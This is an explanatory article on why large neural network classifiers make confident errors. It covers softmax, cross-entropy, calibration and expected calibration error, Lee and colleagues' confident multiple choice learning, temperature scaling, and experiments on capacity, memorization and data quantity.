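# Why large neural networks make confident mistakes: limits of learning, similarity of data, or capacity

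## Confidence, calibration and the three explanations of confident errors

A neural network is a program whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Many networks are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and choose one label from a fixed list. The network also assigns a probability to the label it chooses, called its confidence. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence. Such errors matter because people and machines use the confidence to decide when to check an answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence. If the network makes a confident error, the car gets no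 signal to do this.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a fox squirrel that ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, labelled a sea lion. The same network labelled a dragonfly a manhole cover, and its confidence was 99% both times. *A new set of images that fool AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) explains that earlier research had mostly studied images that an attacker alters on purpose, while these photographs fool a classifier unaltered. Squirrels and sea lions are both among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 learned from.

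The squirrel photograph is not typical, however, because Hendrycks and colleagues were searching for failures. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 pictures and discarded every one that their ResNet-50 models came close to recognising. That left 8,925, from which they eventually picked 80 by hand. Their examples prove that confident errors happen on ordinary photographs, but cannot be used to estimate how often.

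### From scores to probabilities

A classifier does not compute probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one number for each class, the logit or score, which may be positive or negative and of any size. A formula named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For logits z₁ to z_K, one for each of K classes, the probability of class k is:

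p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Johnson (2019) works through an example with three classes in *Linear Classifiers*, a lecture at the University of Michigan. The picture shows a cat, and the logits are 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13 for cat, 0.87 for car and almost zero for frog. The classifier therefore mislabels the cat as a car with 87% confidence.

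Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three scores changes nothing. Doubling all three widens the gaps and raises the confidence in "car" from 87% to 98% without changing the wrong answer. Softmax also has no "none of these" option, so a photograph of something outside the list still receives probabilities that add up to 1 over the listed classes. The most cautious possible output is an even spread across them.

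Language models use the same formula to choose each next word or piece of a word from their vocabulary, so their output probabilities are also a measure of confidence. A model can also state its confidence in words, which may differ from the confidence given by those probabilities.

### Why training rewards high probabilities

Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In Johnson's example, the correct label, cat, has a probability of 0.13, so the loss is −ln(0.13), or 2.04. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* explains that programmers encode the label with no uncertainty, as a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class.

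Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in an answer it already has right. Suppose the logits are 10, 9 and 9, and the first class is correct. The network gives that class a probability of 0.58, for a loss of 0.55. Raising the first logit to 20 increases the probability to 0.99997 and reduces the loss to about 0.00003, but accuracy stays the same because the network had already chosen the correct class. Johnson compares cross-entropy with an older alternative, the support vector machine loss, which falls to zero once the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by 1, so increasing the lead further doesn't reduce the loss.

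Averaged over unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities match the true ones, as Guo and colleagues note, so it does not favour exaggeration as such. If 70% of a large batch of indistinguishable photographs show Norwich terriers and 30% show Norfolk terriers, a network that gives "Norwich" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. One that gives it 99% has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss on the Norfolk photographs is so high. But a real training set is finite, and each photograph in it carries one label. A network that can tell the individual photographs apart can assign each one's label a probability close to 100%, which pushes the training loss towards zero whatever the true odds are.

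### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 answers that a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about 80 are right. Formally, if Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct label and P̂ the confidence, perfect calibration means that P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. A model is overconfident on a set of answers if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. It can also be overconfident at a particular confidence level. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that is right with probability 0.8 when its confidence is 0.9.

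Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a test set seldom contains many answers at exactly the same level. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains that a model is overconfident where the plot runs below the diagonal, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and underconfident where it runs above. The diagram does not show how many answers fall into each bin, so a large gap may involve only a few answers.

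The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and does take the size of the bins into account. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) still treats the two together as the usual tests of calibration. With n answers in total and n_m of them in bin m:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n_m / n) × |accuracy of bin m − average confidence of bin m|

Imagine a network that gives 100 answers. Sixty have an average confidence of 95%, and 51 of those are right, an accuracy of 85%. The other forty have an average confidence of 60%, and 26 of those are right, an accuracy of 65%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so:

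ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

Over the whole set, average confidence is 81% and accuracy is 77%, so the model is overconfident by 4 points. ECE is higher, at 8 points, because it ignores the direction of each gap, so the second group's underconfidence does not offset any of the first group's overconfidence.

ECE uses only the probability of the chosen answer, as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) points out, so in Johnson's example it would include the 0.87 for car but not the 0.13 for cat. Its value also depends partly on where the researcher draws the boundaries between bins. Finally, a network can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The imaginary network would have had an ECE of zero if it had reported 77% for all 100 answers.

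Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. Of a million answers it gives at 99% confidence, about 10,000 are wrong. One wrong answer at 99% confidence is therefore no evidence of overconfidence. To show overconfidence, a researcher has to collect many answers given at 99% confidence and find that clearly fewer than 99% of them are right. Removing a model's overconfidence also does not make its answers more accurate.

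### Why wrong, and why sure?

Why an answer is wrong and why the model is confident in it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A classifier's answer depends on which logit is largest, while its confidence depends on how far that logit is above the others. In the cat example, doubling the scores raises the confidence without changing the answer. A cause that scales up all the logits can therefore make a network overconfident without adding any mistakes. If a cause instead makes the wrong logit the largest, the network makes a mistake, perhaps with low confidence. Explaining the squirrel at 99% requires answering both questions, and the answers may well involve different causes.

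### The capacity explanation comes in two forms

A model's capacity is its ability to fit a wide variety of functions, or rules that map inputs to outputs, according to lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur. Researchers usually gauge it by the number of layers (depth), the number of units in each layer (width) or the number of parameters. A model is over-parametrized when it has more parameters than training examples, and under-parametrized when the examples far outnumber the parameters. In one simulation, Bai and colleagues used an under-parametrized model, with 100 parameters and 2,000 examples. Large image classifiers tend to be over-parametrized, and many can memorize their whole training set.

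Too little capacity can cause an error. Johnson's lecture illustrates this with a linear classifier, the simplest kind, which in effect stores one template picture per class. When it learns from photographs of horses facing both left and right, its horse template ends up with two heads. More training cannot help, because the model cannot store two separate templates for horses. Too little capacity therefore explains why the answer is wrong, but it doesn't explain the model's confidence in it.

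Too much capacity may cause the confidence. Guo and colleagues argue that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its probabilities, and a larger network can raise them more. The high probabilities then carry over to new inputs, on which the network is less accurate than on the examples it has memorized. Bai and colleagues describe this as the common belief about overconfidence, but dispute that it is the full explanation. *Calibration in Deep Learning*, a survey by Wang (2023), also treats high capacity as the general underlying cause, while adding scarce data, wrong labels and the choice of loss. Excess capacity may explain why the network is confident, but it does little to explain why it is wrong. Someone who simply blames "capacity" could mean that the network has too little, which calls for a bigger one, or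 too much, which calls for a smaller or more constrained one.

### Learning limits and data similarity

A learning limit is a failure of the training data, objective or procedure to teach something that the network has the capacity to represent. Lecture slides by Batra, of Georgia Tech, distinguish two sources of error that fit this definition: estimation error, which comes from learning with a finite amount of data, and optimization error, which comes from a training run that stops short of the best solution. In *Confident Multiple Choice Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2017) attribute overconfidence to networks that do not always extract general features. In their example, a network that has seen only frogs and roses might rely on colour alone and classify a red apple as a rose with high confidence. The network may be able to represent shape, but colour separates frogs from roses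 well enough to bring the loss close to zero, so little in the training data would lead the network to learn more. Its reliance on colour would then explain both the error and the high confidence, because the apple is strongly red.

Data similarity covers two things. One is how alike the examples of different classes are. Norwich and Norfolk terriers look so similar that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded such pairs from their collection, reasoning that confusing them reveals little about a classifier's faults. When a photograph doesn't show enough to identify the breed, no classifier of any size can always be right, and Batra's slides call the remaining error Bayes error. Similar classes explain wrong answers but do not, on their own, explain high confidence, because the best output for a photograph that could equally be either breed is 50% for each.

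The other factor is how close a new input is to the training data. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a school bus, a familiar object that appears at an unfamiliar angle when it flips over. An overturned bus may be an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input absent from the training data. A photograph of an object that belongs to none of the network's classes is also out-of-distribution. Training adjusts the logits only where there are examples. Elsewhere, the learned formula still produces logits, but nothing guarantees that the gaps between them will be small.

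Several of these explanations fit the red apple example. The apple shares its colour with roses, the training data contained no apples, and the network learned a crude feature. An example like this cannot show which explanation is correct. To find out, a researcher has to change one thing, hold the rest fixed and see which explanation predicted the result. Four useful changes are enlarging the network, adding data, moving the input away from the training data, and retraining from another random start, which produces a different network because the parameters begin at different values.

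| Explanation | Larger network | More data | Another random start | Input further from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Fewer errors, even on the training set | Errors remain | Mostly the same errors | Not needed: errors already occur on familiar inputs |
| Too much capacity | Confidence rises further above accuracy | Overconfidence shrinks | Similar overconfidence, partly different errors | Not needed: overconfidence already occurs on familiar inputs |
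| Learning limit | Errors remain | Fewer errors, if the data supply what was missing | Same errors if the data or objective is at fault, different ones if the training run is | More errors where the learned feature misleads, still with high confidence |
| Look-alike classes | Errors remain where the input does not settle the class | Same errors, with lower confidence | Confusions between the same classes | Not needed: errors fall between known classes |
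| Distance from the training data | Little change | Little change, unless the data cover the new inputs | Different networks disagree | More errors, and confidence does not fall to match |

The effect of more data, shown in the data column, depends on the kind of data added. Another thousand photographs of frogs and roses would not correct the error on the apple, but a few dozen photographs of apples with their own label might. A researcher who adds more of the same kind of data and sees no improvement has therefore not ruled out a learning limit. If more data of the same kind does help, that points to estimation error, or to excess capacity if confidence falls more than the number of errors.

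Retraining works as a test because an over-parametrized network can fit the same examples in many different ways. Two runs may agree on the whole training set but disagree on an overturned bus, where no training example constrains their answers. If the mistake is an accident of one run, the second network will probably not repeat it. If both networks call the squirrel a sea lion, the cause is something they share, which could be a shortage of capacity, a gap in the training data or a real resemblance between the classes. Enlarging the network helps to separate these causes, because we would expect a larger network to get the squirrel right without new data only if the cause was a shortage of capacity.

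## What Lee and colleagues found in 2017

The red apple example comes from *Confident Multiple Choice Learning*, a paper that Lee and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017. The paper is about ensembles, which are groups of networks whose outputs are combined into one answer, usually by averaging their probabilities. Lee and colleagues wanted a more accurate ensemble, but overconfidence made this harder. Their paper is relevant to the causes of confident errors because it compares networks of the same size that differ only in their training, and some of those networks were confident about classes they had never learned.

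### Multiple choice learning and the oracle loss

The ordinary way to build an ensemble is to train several networks on the same data, each from its own random start. Training this independent ensemble minimises the sum of all the networks' losses:

L_E = sum over all examples i and all networks m of ℓ(y_i, f_m(x_i))

Here x_i is an input, y_i is its correct label, f_m(x_i) is the output of network m, and ℓ is the loss on one example, such as cross-entropy.

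Multiple choice learning, which Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli proposed in 2012, serves systems that work in two stages. The ensemble first produces several plausible answers, and then something else, perhaps a human operator, picks one. In such a system it is enough for one network to be right. The method therefore counts only the smallest of the networks' losses on each example:

L_O = sum over all examples i of the minimum over m of ℓ(y_i, f_m(x_i))

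The oracle loss is the loss an ensemble would have if an all-knowing judge always picked its best output. Only the network that does best on an example learns from it, so small early leads grow and each network ends up a specialist. For example, a network that happens to start out slightly better on frogs gets the frog pictures, improves on frogs, and then gets more of them.

Lee and colleagues reported two error rates. Oracle error is the share of inputs that every network in the ensemble gets wrong. Top-1 error is the share for which the ensemble's single final answer is wrong. For image classification, they averaged the networks' probabilities and took the class with the highest average as the final answer.

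An invented example with three networks shows how the two rates can come apart. The picture shows a frog.

| Network | Frog | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog specialist | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Dog specialist | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Bird specialist | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The frog specialist is right, so the picture does not add to the oracle error, but it adds to the top-1 error because "dog" has the highest average probability. The dog specialist alone causes this mistake. If it had given each class a probability of one third, "frog" would have won with 0.51. The ensemble's confidence in "dog" is just 45%, so only the dog specialist is confidently wrong.

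### Confident specialists on CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as birds and trucks. They trained the networks on 50,000 photographs and tested them on the other 10,000. Each ensemble had five small networks, each with two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) and one further layer that produces the scores. The published error rates are means over five repetitions.

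The independent ensemble had an oracle error of 10.65% and a top-1 error of 15.34%. Multiple choice learning cut the oracle error to 4.40% but raised the top-1 error to 60.40%. So on at least 56% of the test pictures, one of the five networks had the right answer but their averaged prediction was wrong.

The specialists were narrow. One recognised 99.9% of the birds but no pictures from the other nine classes. Another recognised 97.0% of the dogs, 97.4% of the trucks and nothing else. The independently trained networks were generalists, and each recognised between 74.5% and 76.5% of the birds.

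Lee and colleagues conclude that the specialists far outperform ordinary networks on their own classes. That comparison makes the specialists look better than they are, because a network that answered "bird" to every picture would also recognise every bird. A network trained only on bird pictures can bring its loss close to zero by always answering "bird", and its training never penalises it for giving the same answer for a truck. A run with ten networks suggests that something like this happened, since its oracle error was 0.00% but its top-1 error was 76.88%. Ten networks that each named a different class, whatever the picture, would also have an oracle error of zero.

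To measure confidence, the researchers used entropy, which is higher the more evenly a network spreads its probability:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

With ten classes, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all ten have equal shares. A network that gives one class 99% and divides the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.08. Lee and colleagues took one of the specialists and separated the classes on which it was more than 90% accurate from the others. Its entropy was low on its own classes, as expected, but also on the others. Since most specialists recognised 0.0% of the pictures outside their own classes, nearly all of the low-entropy answers on those other classes must have been confident errors.

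### Penalising confidence outside the specialty

The remedy has three parts, and its centre is a new loss, the confident oracle loss. The network that does best on an example still learns the correct label. Every other network now receives a penalty for any departure from an even spread:

L_C = sum over i and m of [v_im × ℓ(y_i, P_m(x_i)) + β × (1 − v_im) × D(U ‖ P_m(x_i))]

P_m(x_i) is the set of probabilities that network m gives for input x_i, and U is the even spread. The switch v_im is 1 for the one network that gets example i and 0 for the others, while β sets the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With K classes it is:

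D(U ‖ P) = sum over all classes k of (1/K) × ln((1/K) / p_k)

The penalty is zero when P gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, if the network gives one class 99% and divides the rest evenly among the others, the penalty is about 3.8 before multiplication by β.

Training processes the pictures in small batches. All the networks classify each picture, and the procedure assigns it to the network that gives the smallest total loss, including the penalties for the others. That network then adjusts its parameters towards the correct label, and the rest adjust theirs towards an even spread across the classes. This change alone reduced the top-1 error from 60.40% to 15.65%, with the oracle error almost unchanged at 4.49%. Each network's entropy stayed low on its own classes and rose on the others. The new ensemble was still slightly less accurate than the independent one, which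 had a top-1 error of 15.34%.

The next addition, feature sharing, acts inside the networks. At an early layer, each network adds a random selection of the other networks' intermediate values to its own, and each value has a 70% chance of being selected. A network that specializes in birds can then use patterns that other networks found in trucks and dogs. The random selection keeps the networks from depending too much on each other. The researchers avoided sharing at later layers because they expected overfitting there. Top-1 error fell to 14.83%, but oracle error rose to 5.12%.

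Stochastic labeling replaces the penalty with a method that takes less computation. When a picture is assigned to another network, the procedure draws one of the ten labels at random and trains the network on it as if it were correct. A network cannot predict random labels, so over many draws its loss is lowest when it gives all ten classes the same probability. On average, the parameter updates are exactly those of the KL penalty. With stochastic labeling, top-1 error was 14.78% and oracle error was 3.32%.

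The penalty therefore accounted for nearly all of the recovery from 60.40%. The other two parts added 0.87 points, which took the method past the independent ensemble.

### Larger networks and unfamiliar images

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with three larger designs that were standard at the time, again in ensembles of five. The numbers in their names count layers. These are the top-1 errors on CIFAR-10:

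| Design | One network | Independent ensemble | Multiple choice learning | Confident multiple choice learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-17 | 10.65% | 8.21% | 45.58% | 7.83% |
| GoogLeNet-18 | 10.15% | 7.97% | 52.03% | 7.51% |
| ResNet-20 | 14.03% | 10.18% | 53.37% | 8.75% |

Plain multiple choice learning failed with every design, even though each ensemble had an oracle error of about 2.5%. It also failed on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where its top-1 errors ranged from 37.92% to 45.30%, compared with about 4% for independent ensembles. Replacing the small networks with deeper ones did not fix the specialists' overconfidence.

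The house numbers also served as unfamiliar images. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 have no label for a digit, so every answer they give is wrong and the test measures only their confidence. The networks trained with the penalty gave high-entropy answers, although they had never seen a house number. Specialists trained without it gave low-entropy answers. So did an ensemble of five independent networks, even after adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the data. Earlier researchers had recommended this training for better uncertainty estimates. The ensemble result matters most for ordinary networks, because those five had trained on all ten classes and were still confident about images unlike anything in their data.

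### Two readings of the red apple

When introducing feature sharing, Lee and colleagues write that deep networks are overconfident primarily because they "do not always extract general features from data". Their example is a network trained on frogs and roses that judges a red apple by colour alone. They add that specialist networks may be more prone to this, since each learns from a narrower range of pictures.

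The example supports the learning-limit and data-similarity explanations equally well, and the two are largely compatible. An apple is much closer to a rose in colour than in shape, so how similar two inputs are for the network's classification depends on the features it has learned. A useful check would be to show the network a green apple. If it relies on colour alone, it should call the apple a frog with the same high confidence.

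### What the experiments can and cannot support

Lee and colleagues mention capacity only in an aside, where they observe that networks of equal capacity would all give the same outputs if each reached the best possible value of the independent loss. They do not say that confident errors come from learning limits or data similarity rather than from capacity, though these findings could suggest this.

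Their best evidence for a learning limit comes from giving each picture to the best two, three or four of the five networks instead of only the best one. Without the penalty, top-1 error fell from 60.40% with one network to 20.66%, 16.24% and 15.65%. Giving every picture to all five would be independent training, which had an error of 15.34%. The networks and the pictures stayed the same, and only the share of the pictures that each network learned from changed. With the penalty, top-1 error stayed between 14.25% and 14.78% regardless of the share. In these ensembles, then, the training procedure caused the damaging overconfidence, and changing the procedure removed it.

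But each specialist network learned little about most classes because the oracle loss kept most of the data from it, whereas ordinary classifiers learn from every class. The experiment shows that a network can become confident about classes it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't show that this is why an ordinary network labels a squirrel a sea lion. Only the house-number test involved ordinary networks, and it covered one kind of unfamiliar image.

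The comparison of designs does not settle whether capacity causes confident mistakes either. The small networks trained for 200 passes through the data, ResNet-20 for 164 and the other two for 100, and the designs differ in much besides size. Lee and colleagues did not run a controlled test, which would change the size of one design and hold the rest fixed. Inoue (2019) ran such a test on a toy problem in *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level*, and going from 10 hidden units to 100 removed errors made with almost 100% confidence. Lee and colleagues also did not measure calibration, so their results cannot show whether the larger designs were more overconfident than the small ones on familiar pictures, as the excess-capacity explanation predicts.

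The apple was an illustration, not an experiment. The paper comes closest to testing the idea behind it with feature sharing, where the improvement from 15.65% to 14.83% fits the claim that broader features help. But sharing also increases the number of parameters behind each prediction, which the researchers raise as a possible cause of overfitting. The gain might come from more general features, the added capacity, or both.

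### The other 2017 paper, on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Kimin Lee also led a second paper that year, with Jinwoo Shin and two researchers at the University of Michigan. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018, applied the same KL penalty to a single network. The classifier learns the correct labels of its training pictures as usual, and the penalty acts on pictures from outside the training data. There are no specialists, so the setup is closer to that of an ordinary classifier.

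The researchers judged the result using a simple detector that accepted an input if the classifier's confidence was above a threshold and rejected it otherwise. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar test pictures, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it rejected.

The penalty raised the share of LSUN pictures that a 13-layer VGGNet rejected from 46.3% to 100% when the network classified house numbers and the outside examples were CIFAR-10 pictures. LSUN is a collection of scenes that was not used in the training. When the network instead classified CIFAR-10 pictures and the outside examples were house numbers, rejection of house numbers rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but rejection of LSUN scenes fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. The researchers attribute this to house numbers not adequately representing other kinds of unfamiliar image. This weakens the earlier test on the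 ensembles, which used house numbers as its only unfamiliar images.

A two-dimensional simulation suggested that outside examples help most when they lie close to the training data. With 100 outside points scattered over a wide area, the classifier remained overconfident near its training data. With 100 points from a smaller area around the data, it was confident only where it had labelled examples, even though the outside points didn't cover the rest of the wide area. The team therefore trained a second network to generate images near the edge of the training data, and used those for the penalty. The share of unfamiliar LSUN scenes that the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected then rose from 14.0% to 39.1%, which means it still accepted about six in ten.

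In the detection paper, Lee and colleagues had worried that the penalty would make the classifier less accurate, and they credit the "high expressive power" of deep networks for preventing this. With house numbers as the outside examples, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.14% before the penalty was added and 80.56% after. The network therefore had the capacity to be confident about familiar pictures and unconfident about house numbers, but standard training had not included that goal. A learning limit is thus a good explanation for the network's confidence on that kind of input. These results don't explain why the classifier still mislabelled about a fifth of the familiar pictures.

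### Multiple choice learning after 2017

*Auxiliary Class Based Multiple Choice Learning* (Kim, Jung and Park, 2021) shows that the penalty can make an ensemble underconfident. Its example has two networks, one specializing in dogs and the other in airplanes. When shown an airplane, the airplane specialist gives that class a probability of 1, while the dog specialist gives each class one half, as it was trained to do. The average for airplane is 75%, although the ensemble has the knowledge it needs to be certain. By the same arithmetic, one perfect specialist and four networks that spread their probability evenly over ten classes would together give the right answer a probability of only 28%.

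Kim and colleagues confirmed the effect by training on the dog and airplane images in CIFAR-10. Confident multiple choice learning, which was meant to reduce overconfidence, made the ensemble badly underconfident. It got 96.8% of the answers right, but its confidence clustered near 75%.

Their alternative gives each network an extra label that means "not one of my classes". The dog specialist can put all its probability on that label when given an airplane. The program deletes the extra label before averaging and rescales what is left, so the airplane specialist alone determines the prediction, and confidence in the test rose close to 100%. The method also fixes which network specialises in which class after the first five passes through the data, and adds a module that combines the early features of all the networks.

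With the extra label alone, ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks had a top-1 error of 12.42% on CIFAR-10, worse than the 10.83% of confident multiple choice learning. All three changes together reduced the error to 9.74%, compared with 10.18% for an independent ensemble. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Kim and colleagues found that the 2017 method did slightly worse than independent training with all three designs they tested. Its advantage over ordinary ensembles may be limited to easier datasets.

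More recent work has mostly stopped aiming for a single answer. In *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning*, Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) apply the method to problems with several correct answers, such as locating sounds when more than one source may be active. They train the system to score each candidate answer so that it can keep all the candidates instead of having to merge them.

Letzelter, Malard and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Multiple Choice Learning of Low-Rank Adapters for Language Modeling*. They leave the original model unchanged and train several adapters (small sets of additional parameters). For each training text, the adapter that gives the text the highest probability receives most of the update. The others receive a small share, because under the strict oracle loss a few adapters may always score best and leave the rest untrained. In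 a test on sequences from two different random processes, a single adapter learned roughly the average of the two, while a pair of adapters recovered each process separately. The researchers also used the method to caption sounds and images, where disagreement between specialists is useful because several descriptions may be equally good. None of these experiments tests why a network is confident when it is wrong.

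Combining the specialists is still difficult when a system needs a single answer. *Compote* (2026) applies the same kind of training to recommendation systems, using a loss equivalent to an existing variant of multiple choice learning. It notes that the literature on that variant does not address how to recombine the candidates at prediction time.

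## Experiments that vary the size of the network

Lee and colleagues' larger designs also differed in structure and training length, so their experiments could not isolate the effect of capacity. In the best-known attempt to isolate it, also from 2017, Guo and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed in one respect at a time and measured the ECE of each. Their results are the main evidence for the view that large networks are overconfident because of their size.

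### Depth, width and regularization

They first compared an old network with a new one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, misclassified 44.92% of the test photographs and had an ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer ResNet misclassified 27.83%, but its ECE was 0.165 and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Nearly two decades of design changes separate the two networks, so the researchers also ran four narrower comparisons.

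Two experiments changed the size of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. One varied the number of layers and kept 64 filters in each, while the other kept 14 layers and varied the number of filters. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated, and expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both depth and width, even though larger networks can make fewer errors.

The other two comparisons kept the network's size fixed. Batch normalization rescales the values passing between layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network raised accuracy slightly but made calibration worse. Weight decay penalizes large parameter values. Increasing it in a 110-layer ResNet kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. A network of fixed size can therefore be more or less overconfident, depending on how tightly training constrains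 it. Guo and colleagues concluded that high capacity and weak regularization (constraints that discourage overfitting) are closely related to miscalibration, but said they could not claim a causal link.

The training record of one 110-layer ResNet fits the researchers' explanation that a network keeps raising its confidence after it has fitted the training labels. After 250 passes through the data, they reduced the size of the parameter updates, and both the error and the loss on test photographs dropped immediately. The test loss then started to rise while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

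An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network gets 71 of 100 test pictures right, giving the correct label a probability of 0.90 on those and 0.05 on the other 29. Its average loss is 0.94. With more training it gets 73 right, and the two probabilities move to 0.99 and 0.01. The average loss rises to 1.25 because the network has become so confident in its 27 remaining errors. Guo and colleagues describe this as overfitting in the probabilities but not in the answers.

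### Lowering confidence without changing any answer

Guo and colleagues also tested ways to correct the confidence after training. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between the logits and so lowers the confidence. These are the results for Johnson's picture of a cat, with its logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7:

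| Temperature | Cat | Car | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The answer is "car" at every temperature. The researchers chose the temperature T that gave the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled pictures held out from training (5,000 for CIFAR-100).

On the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 and left the error rate at 27.83%. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate factor for each class, but the factors came out almost equal and calibration did not improve further. The ResNet's logits were thus too large by roughly one common factor, and dividing by it removed nearly all of the overconfidence.

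The confidence and the errors can therefore have separate causes. Scaling did not remove whatever made the ResNet misclassify more than a quarter of the pictures. The result does not identify what inflated the logits, but it is consistent with training having inflated them. The network is almost always right on its training pictures, so very high confidence is justified there. Only pictures from outside the training set can show that its confidence is too high elsewhere.

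### Networks that can memorize random labels

This account holds only if large networks can fit almost any set of training labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether they can. The researchers replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck", and trained standard networks on them without changing the training settings. A network can only fit such labels by memorizing them, because there is no pattern to learn. The table shows results for training without weight decay or altered copies of the pictures. The last two designs are plain networks without convolutional layers.

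| Design | Parameters | Accuracy on random training labels | Test accuracy after random labels | Test accuracy after true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

A larger Inception network also fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues proved that a suitable two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of values describing each example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, so about 103,000 parameters would be enough to fit any labels on them. All four networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

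With the true labels, all four networks fitted the training set completely or very nearly, yet their error rates on new pictures ranged from 14% to 49%. A lack of room for the training labels therefore does not explain their test errors. The networks have similar numbers of parameters, so the difference in error rates must come mainly from what each design tends to learn from the same pictures. This favours a learning limit over a shortage of capacity, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a network that can store 50,000 labels may still be unable to represent a rule that is right for every possible picture.

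The experiment doesn't show that excess capacity causes test errors either. The same Inception design was wrong on about 90% of new pictures after training on random labels and on 14% after training on true ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls this a puzzle for the classical theory of learning, which attributes good performance on new data to a method having only simple functions to choose from. Deep networks often perform well even though they can represent very complicated functions.

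In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but they made more errors on new pictures as the share of random labels grew. So a network with spare capacity will learn wrong labels along with right ones, and the resulting errors come from the data.

### The same network with more data

A network's ability to memorize depends on the amount of data as well as the network's size. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) varied the amount of data and kept the network the same. They trained a small vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and compares them, to tell cars from trucks in artificial pictures that another network had generated in the style of CIFAR-10. One copy went through the same 10,000 pictures 100 times, while another received 10,000 new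 pictures on each pass, a million in total.

The copy trained on repeated pictures was well calibrated early in training, when it still misclassified more than 20% of the test pictures. As it began to memorize its training set, it gave most of its answers with 90% confidence or more. By the end, its error on the training pictures was approaching zero and its test ECE was close to its test error. A network that is 100% confident in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so this copy was about as overconfident as a network can be. The copy trained on new pictures had the same number of parameters, but its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05.

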